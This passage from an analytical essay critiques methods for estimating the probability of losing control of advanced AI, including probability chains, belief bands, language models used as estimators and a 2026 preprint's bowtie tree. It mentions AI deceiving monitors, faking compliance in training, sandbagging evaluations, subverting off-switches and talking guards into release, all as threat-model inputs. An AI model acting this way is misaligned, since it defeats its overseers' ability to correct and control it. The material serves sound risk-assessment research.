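| People fail to make its goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| It does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
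| **Product** | **0.51** | **0.10** | | **0.25** |

Equal weights give 0.26. The range from 0.10 to 0.51 rests on estimates by Baum and colleagues, not by the two experts, so it doesn't directly measure how far the experts disagree. Baum and colleagues say that they made the estimates with little effort, mainly as an illustration, and that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They also think it far from certain that anyone will create a seed AI. If the probability that someone does were 0.1 instead of 1, the result would fall from 0.25 to 0.025. The result could be almost anything if both experts are wrong.

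The table is still useful for seeing which disagreements matter. Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1, partly because the AI of 2017 was far from able to outwit people by lying. That reason is weaker now. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites evidence of models keeping up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. Yet raising the weight to 0.9 would lift the total only to 0.29, because the two values for containment are so close. The dispute over whether people can give an AI safe goals affects the total much more, moving it from 0.18 if Goertzel's view gets full weight to 0.42 if Bostrom's does.

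### Do long chains give low answers?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a single chain instead of a tree in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The chain runs to 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% |
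| They have good reason to use it | 80% |
| AI that never grabs power is much harder to make than tempting AI that sometimes would | 40% |
| Some AI in use does grab power, with over a trillion dollars in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has lost power for good | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

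One objection is that long chains push estimates down. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and gives the example of a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, supposed a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method could mislead. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Forecasters may not adjust enough for that, and they may hesitate to assign any step a probability close to 100%. A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome.

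If each probability in a chain assumes that the earlier steps have happened, their product is exactly the probability that all the steps happen. People can also overestimate how likely a series of events is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Splitting the story into steps is one way to correct for this.

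Multiplying probabilities along a chain magnifies small errors. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points would make the product 12%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8%. Few people could defend a judgement like "40%" to within ten points, so the chain is too imprecise to separate his original estimate from his revised one.

In reply to SaferAI's post, a commenter named Fabien argued that experts would do better to estimate total damage directly. An expert asked about the total can allow for what the cyber models leave out, such as more criminals taking up a profitable attack or victims improving their defences. He added that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, the analyst's model has merely hidden their disagreement.

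SaferAI answered that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that with broad ones each expert may picture a different scenario. It cited a textbook and three older studies in favour of splitting broad questions up, but acknowledged that the gain might be lost when the pieces are recombined. It hopes to use both methods and check one against the other. That seems best for loss of control too. If someone's chain gives 5% and their direct estimate is 20%, they should look for the step or the missing route that explains the gap.

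### Bands, belief and plausibility

Some researchers think assessors should not be asked for a single probability. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have assessors place each risk in a band, with likelihood levels a factor of ten apart. They argue that novel or very rare events have too little history to support anything more precise.

A probability band is often precise enough for a decision. A regulator that tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year does not need to know whether the true figure is 1 in 200 or 1 in 500, because both are too high. But bands widen quickly when an analyst multiplies them. If three steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, their product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. Where the boundaries fall also affects which estimates are grouped together. With a boundary at 10%, Carlsmith's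 revision would move his estimate up a band, while the figures for Bostrom and Goertzel, 0.51 and 0.10, would fall in the same band.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects that a probability doesn't separate randomness from ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone judging by the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3.

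For AI risk, Lohn suggests three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N). Two very different states of mind can then produce the same probability:

| C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
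| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert with the numbers in the top row knows everything relevant and has strong evidence against catastrophe, while an expert with the numbers in the bottom row knows almost nothing. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both can't tell which is which.

The match depends on Lohn's formula, which leaves out I (ignorance). If the expert in the bottom row split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability would be 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.5. The rules for combining experts matter even more. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their belief to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If they assign the rest to safety, it is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the rule. Lohn accepts that this variation is an important shortcoming.

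His larger claim is that the uncertainty in AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, though he thinks probability often suits cyberattacks because they are common enough for statistics. The quantified version of ASI-PATH supports this claim, because replacing one unsupported assumption with another can cut its result tenfold without any new evidence.

But there are good reasons to keep the numbers. Someone choosing between two safeguards has to compare their effects, and learning that catastrophe is 99.7% plausible with either one does not help. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. As Murray and colleagues point out, a forecast that damage will rise tenfold is much easier to refute than a forecast that it will rise "significantly". Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have less practice with them.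 He advises continuing to ask for probabilities, but also asking how strong the evidence is on each side. For loss of control, the strength of the evidence may be more useful to know than the probability.

### When the expert is a language model

All these methods rely on people who can turn what they know into numbers, which is hard even for specialists. In the cyber study, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The nine experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

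Language models are cheaper and faster than human experts. On the one scenario that both estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large as Claude's. Claude's five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. That may be because they were five versions of one model, and if so, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

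The instructions may have contributed to the low figures. In the prompt published with their method, Murray and colleagues tell the model that it has been overconfident in the past and that "real-world friction" from AI errors makes an attacker's failure more likely. In the cyber study, Claude gave such friction as a reason why AI might hinder some attackers.

The method is also circular, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much AI would help attackers and its own Cybench score set the level of "current" AI. If Claude misjudged what such models can do, the error could distort most of the nine scenarios in the same direction. Murray and colleagues had a human expert check all of Claude's estimates for implausible values, but that check might miss a modest error shared by all of them.

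The problem would be worse for loss of control, because the estimates would come from the kind of system whose trustworthiness is in question. Murray and colleagues warn that if a model deliberately underperformed on tests, every risk estimate based on its scores would be too low. If the same model also served as the expert, it could lower the estimates further.

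## Checking a finished tree

A preprint from June 2026 estimates a 12.8% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. It includes a full table of inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation. The figures for this tree below are original calculations from that table unless credited to the preprint.

### The tree and its sources

The preprint uses a bowtie diagram, which has the top event in the middle, a fault tree of causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right. In the diagram, six threats could lead to loss of control. Each has two or three barriers and succeeds only if all of them fail.

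| Threat | Probability | Barriers, with their probabilities of failure | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 | Containment 0.6, compute controls 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Safety tests and audits 0.5, international governance 0.55, compute controls 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Deception (the AI only pretends to share people's goals) | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.6, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.7% |
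| Locked-in values (the AI no longer accepts correction) | 0.12 | Oversight protocols 0.55, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Subverted off-switches | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, spare kill switches 0.6, compute controls 0.4 | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Access control and licensing 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 2.5% |

Compute controls are limits on computing power and on the size of AI models.

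The numbers come from surveys, books, reports and online discussions, but often indirectly. For 11 of the 17 barrier entries, the source notes contain the words "No direct quote", and the value is inferred from a more general discussion. The 0.6 for containment, for example, rests partly on informal role-playing experiments in which a person playing an AI often talked a human guard into releasing it. In another note, a figure of about 65% for AI resisting shutdown is attributed to Carlsmith, but neither of the two 65% steps in Carlsmith's chain is about shutdown.

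The preprint reports that its result agrees with expert estimates. That agreement is weak support for the result, because many of the inputs came from the same small group of experts and surveys.

Two of the threats also fit the tree badly. An AI that subverts its off-switches has already defeated a barrier, yet the same path lists spare kill switches as a barrier, so the tree may count one failure twice. In malicious misuse, people turn an aligned AI into a weapon, and if the AI does what they ask, it isn't clear that anyone has lost control of it. The misuse path accounts for a fifth of the total. Its threat is the least likely of the six, but its result is the second largest because it has only two barriers. A third barrier that failed 45% of the time would cut the path from 2.5% to 1.1%.

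### Redoing the sum

Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the six results gives 12.4%. The published median is slightly higher because the ranges for several threats extend further above their central values than below them.

Adding the paths' probabilities is exact only if no two paths can both happen. The preprint assumes the threats are mutually exclusive, with negligible overlap, but an AI that seeks power may well also deceive people and resist shutdown. At the top of their ranges, the six threat probabilities add up to 1.28, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. If the paths are independent, the OR formula gives a combined probability of 11.8%.

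### Why the interval is so narrow

The top of the preprint's 90% interval is only 1.3 times the bottom. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) found that this ratio was about ten or more in most of the older assessments of whole nuclear plants they examined. The intervals were that wide even though the engineers who did the assessments had data on component failures and usually left out uncertainty about the model itself.

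The preprint presents its narrow interval as a sign of robustness, but the interval is narrow mainly because each simulation run draws the 6 threat probabilities and 17 barrier probabilities separately. A run that draws a high value for one input usually draws a low value for another, so most of the errors cancel.

That would be reasonable if errors in the inputs were independent, but the 17 entries cover only 11 different barriers. Compute controls appear on three paths, and drawing a value separately for each path can make them strong on one and weak on another in the same run. An analyst who underestimates how well AI can deceive people will also be too optimistic about several barriers. If every input were at the same percentile of its range in each run, the 90% interval would be 6.4% to 23.5%. The sum is 4.3% with every input at its lowest value and 30% with every input at its highest.

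The preprint's own sensitivity analysis, which changes some inputs and holds the rest fixed to see how far the result moves, supports the same conclusion. Setting all six threat probabilities to their lowest values gives 8.2%, and setting them to their highest gives 17.9%. Both results are well outside the 90% interval because six low or six high values almost never occur together when each probability is drawn separately. Anyone who reads the interval as the range of reasonable answers will therefore be misled.

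The analysis also ranks groups of barriers, with alignment techniques first because they move the result by about 10.5% of its value in either direction. The preprint did not test compute controls, but changing their failure probability from 0.4 to 0.3 or 0.5 moves the sum by 11.6% of its value, more than any group it did test.

### When failures are linked

The preprint also assumes the barriers fail independently. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption common in AI risk models but rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. An AI that can fool its monitors may also be able to fake compliance during training meant to make it accept correction.

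As in the power grid example, this kind of dependence raises the risk across an AND gate. On the deception path, the three barriers fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail 13.5% of the time. If the two weaker barriers always fail when the strongest one does, all three fail 45% of the time. This is the maximum, because the strongest barrier holds the other 55% of the time.

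Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives a real example from the Fukushima nuclear complex in Japan, where a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators in 2011. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

Dependence between the inputs to an OR gate lowers the risk. Two independent paths with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of at least one disaster. If the paths always occur together, the chance is 10%, because the second never occurs without the first.

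Both effects matter for the loss-of-control tree. The table below keeps every input at its central value and changes only the links between failures:

| | Paths never coincide | Paths are independent | Paths coincide as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers on a path fail independently | 12.4% | 11.8% | 2.7% |
| Barriers on a path fail together as far as possible | 38% | 32% | 9% |

These are extreme cases, and no data show where the truth lies between them. An AI capable of defeating several barriers on one path could probably also use several paths, so both kinds of dependence are likely. Dependence between barriers raises the estimate and could triple it on its own, while dependence between paths lowers it.

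### The severity score

The preprint rates the severity of each of its six consequences, from economic breakdown to human extinction, between 7 and 10 on a ten-point scale. It reports an "expected severity" of 1.85, which it describes as conditional on loss of control, and presents this as a sign that mitigation would work in most scenarios.

The score looks mild because the formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, rather than assuming that control has been lost. If losing control always led to extinction, with a severity of 10, and to nothing else, the same formula would give 0.128 × 10 = 1.28, which is a better score than the preprint's own result.

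Without that factor, the score is about 14 on a scale with a maximum of 10. It can exceed the maximum because the formula adds consequences that can occur together, and their probabilities after loss of control sum to 1.6. In a proper event tree, those probabilities would sum to 1, so the average severity couldn't exceed 10.

If the barriers on this side of the bowtie all failed every time, the six severities would add up to 52 instead of 14. The reduction in the score comes entirely from the failure probabilities that the preprint assumed, so it is not evidence that mitigation works.

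### What the nuclear record can test

Reworking a tree can expose mistakes, but it can't show that a tree without obvious mistakes gives the right answer. Showing that requires comparing predictions with events, and nuclear engineers have been arguing about one such comparison for decades.

By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). WASH-1400's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies fewer than one such accident in that time. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima.

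Other researchers count differently, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive public record. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts only three to five. The rates below come from Raju and from the estimates that Siu and colleagues collected:

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
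| Fukushima's reactors only, against all reactors with similar containment | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| All reactors that ever supplied a grid, including experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Commercial reactors, Fukushima as three accidents | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Commercial reactors, Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Only the most severe (Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
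| US light-water reactors only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

Raju argues for counting Fukushima as three accidents, because all three reactors contribute to the operating time in the denominator. That is right for calculating a rate, but one tsunami caused all three accidents, so they are much weaker evidence of how accurate the estimates are than three separate accidents would be.

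Recent risk assessments of US plants give much lower rates, from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that such assessments dramatically underestimate the risk.

Siu and colleagues object that using global rates treats all reactors as interchangeable and unchanging. Estimates for US boiling-water reactors alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators have made many changes since Three Mile Island. They accept that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts to re-examine their models, but they don't think a regulator can learn much about a particular plant from a global average. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) adds that a real reactor will suffer at most one core-damage accident, so a "frequency"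 for a single reactor only makes sense within a model.

The objection has some force. If the accident rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, US reactors would have had about a 17% chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, so Three Mile Island alone does not refute the estimate, though it doesn't confirm it either. From the US record, Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% range of roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year.

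Raju mainly criticises the manufacturers of newer reactors, whose estimates go as low as 1 in 10 million. He calculates that the accident record makes such figures almost impossible, even if reactors have become up to 50 times safer over the industry's history. But the manufacturers' figures are hundreds or thousands of times lower than the historical rate, so assuming at most a 50-fold improvement largely rules them out from the start. His aviation example is a better reason for scepticism. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but this happened twice in 52,000 hours.

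Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates used for individual components in reactor trees generally agree with operating experience, so the larger errors are more likely to come from missing scenarios and from links between failures. WASH-1400, for example, gave fire only a cursory analysis, and engineers developed detailed fire models after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The loss-of-control tree is in a worse position, because it could have the same gaps and nobody has checked its components.

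### Tests without a catastrophe

There is no record of AI catastrophes to check a tree against, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the analysis. Jackson and colleagues' 2026 workshop did not settle what to use instead, but it produced several partial tests.

One way to check a finished tree is to test parts of it by experiment. In an "uplift" study, researchers measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI model's help. An analyst can compare the result with the tree's estimate before using that estimate as an input. For the loss-of-control tree, a developer could instruct a model to deceive its monitors, measure how often they miss it, and compare that rate with the assumed 0.5. The result would apply to today's models and might be a poor guide to those of 2060.

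Another check is whether the ranking of inputs by importance stays the same when the estimates change. The preprint does poorly on this check. In its sensitivity analysis, better governance and better shutdown mechanisms each reduce the risk by about 5% or 6% of its value. If the barriers on each path are as likely as possible to fail together, the same improvements don't reduce the risk at all, because another barrier on each path is already at least as strong as the improved one.

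The workshop's participants also favoured building several models with different structures. Two models may disagree about the level of risk but agree on which safeguard reduces it most, and that is enough for some decisions. The participants wanted analysts to record the evidence behind each assumption and to revise the tree when an assumption fails or a much more capable AI model appears, rather than only on fixed dates.

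If an incomplete tree gives a lower bound on risk, as they argue, it can help a developer find the main dangers and compare safeguards, but it can't show that the risk is below an acceptable limit. The lower bound holds only if the tree doesn't overestimate the probability of the paths it includes. The preprint omits some routes to catastrophe, but the 12.8% figure could still be too high if the barriers work better than assumed.

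### Allowing for a flawed tree

A tree's result is the probability of catastrophe *if the tree is sound*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it is not. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Take a tree that gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that the tree is unsound, and the risk in that case is 10%, the corrected figure is

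0.001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00595,

or about 0.6%, six times the tree's own result. Most of that comes from the possibility of a flaw. Adding safeguards until the tree gave 0.01% would lower the corrected figure only to 0.51%, if the other two numbers stayed the same. Halving the chance that the tree is unsound would lower it to about 0.35%.

The 5% and 10% figures are judgements. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody can estimate such numbers accurately, but they offer some evidence that serious errors are common. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Given these error rates, 5% does not seem pessimistic for a new, untested kind of tree.

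Ord and colleagues also distinguish flaws in an argument's background theory, its model and its calculations. The preprint's calculation of the 12.8% is mostly sound. Its spreadsheet and a separate computer program produced matching results, and the table of inputs gives nearly the same figure. The weakness is in the model, especially its assumption that the barriers are independent, and running the same model in a second program could not have revealed it.

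A flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but note that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. The loss-of-control estimate is not extremely low, so correcting it could raise or lower it. With a 30% chance that the preprint's tree is unsound, the corrected figure would be 9.6% if the risk in that case were 2%, and 21% if it were 40%.

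A second, independent argument can reduce the chance of relying on a flawed one. If two trees both gave 0.1%, and each had an independent 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be 0.25%, and the corrected figure would fall from 0.6% to about 0.12%. But two AI trees that took their numbers from the same surveys and assumed independent barriers could easily be wrong for the same reason, so the second would add much less reassurance.
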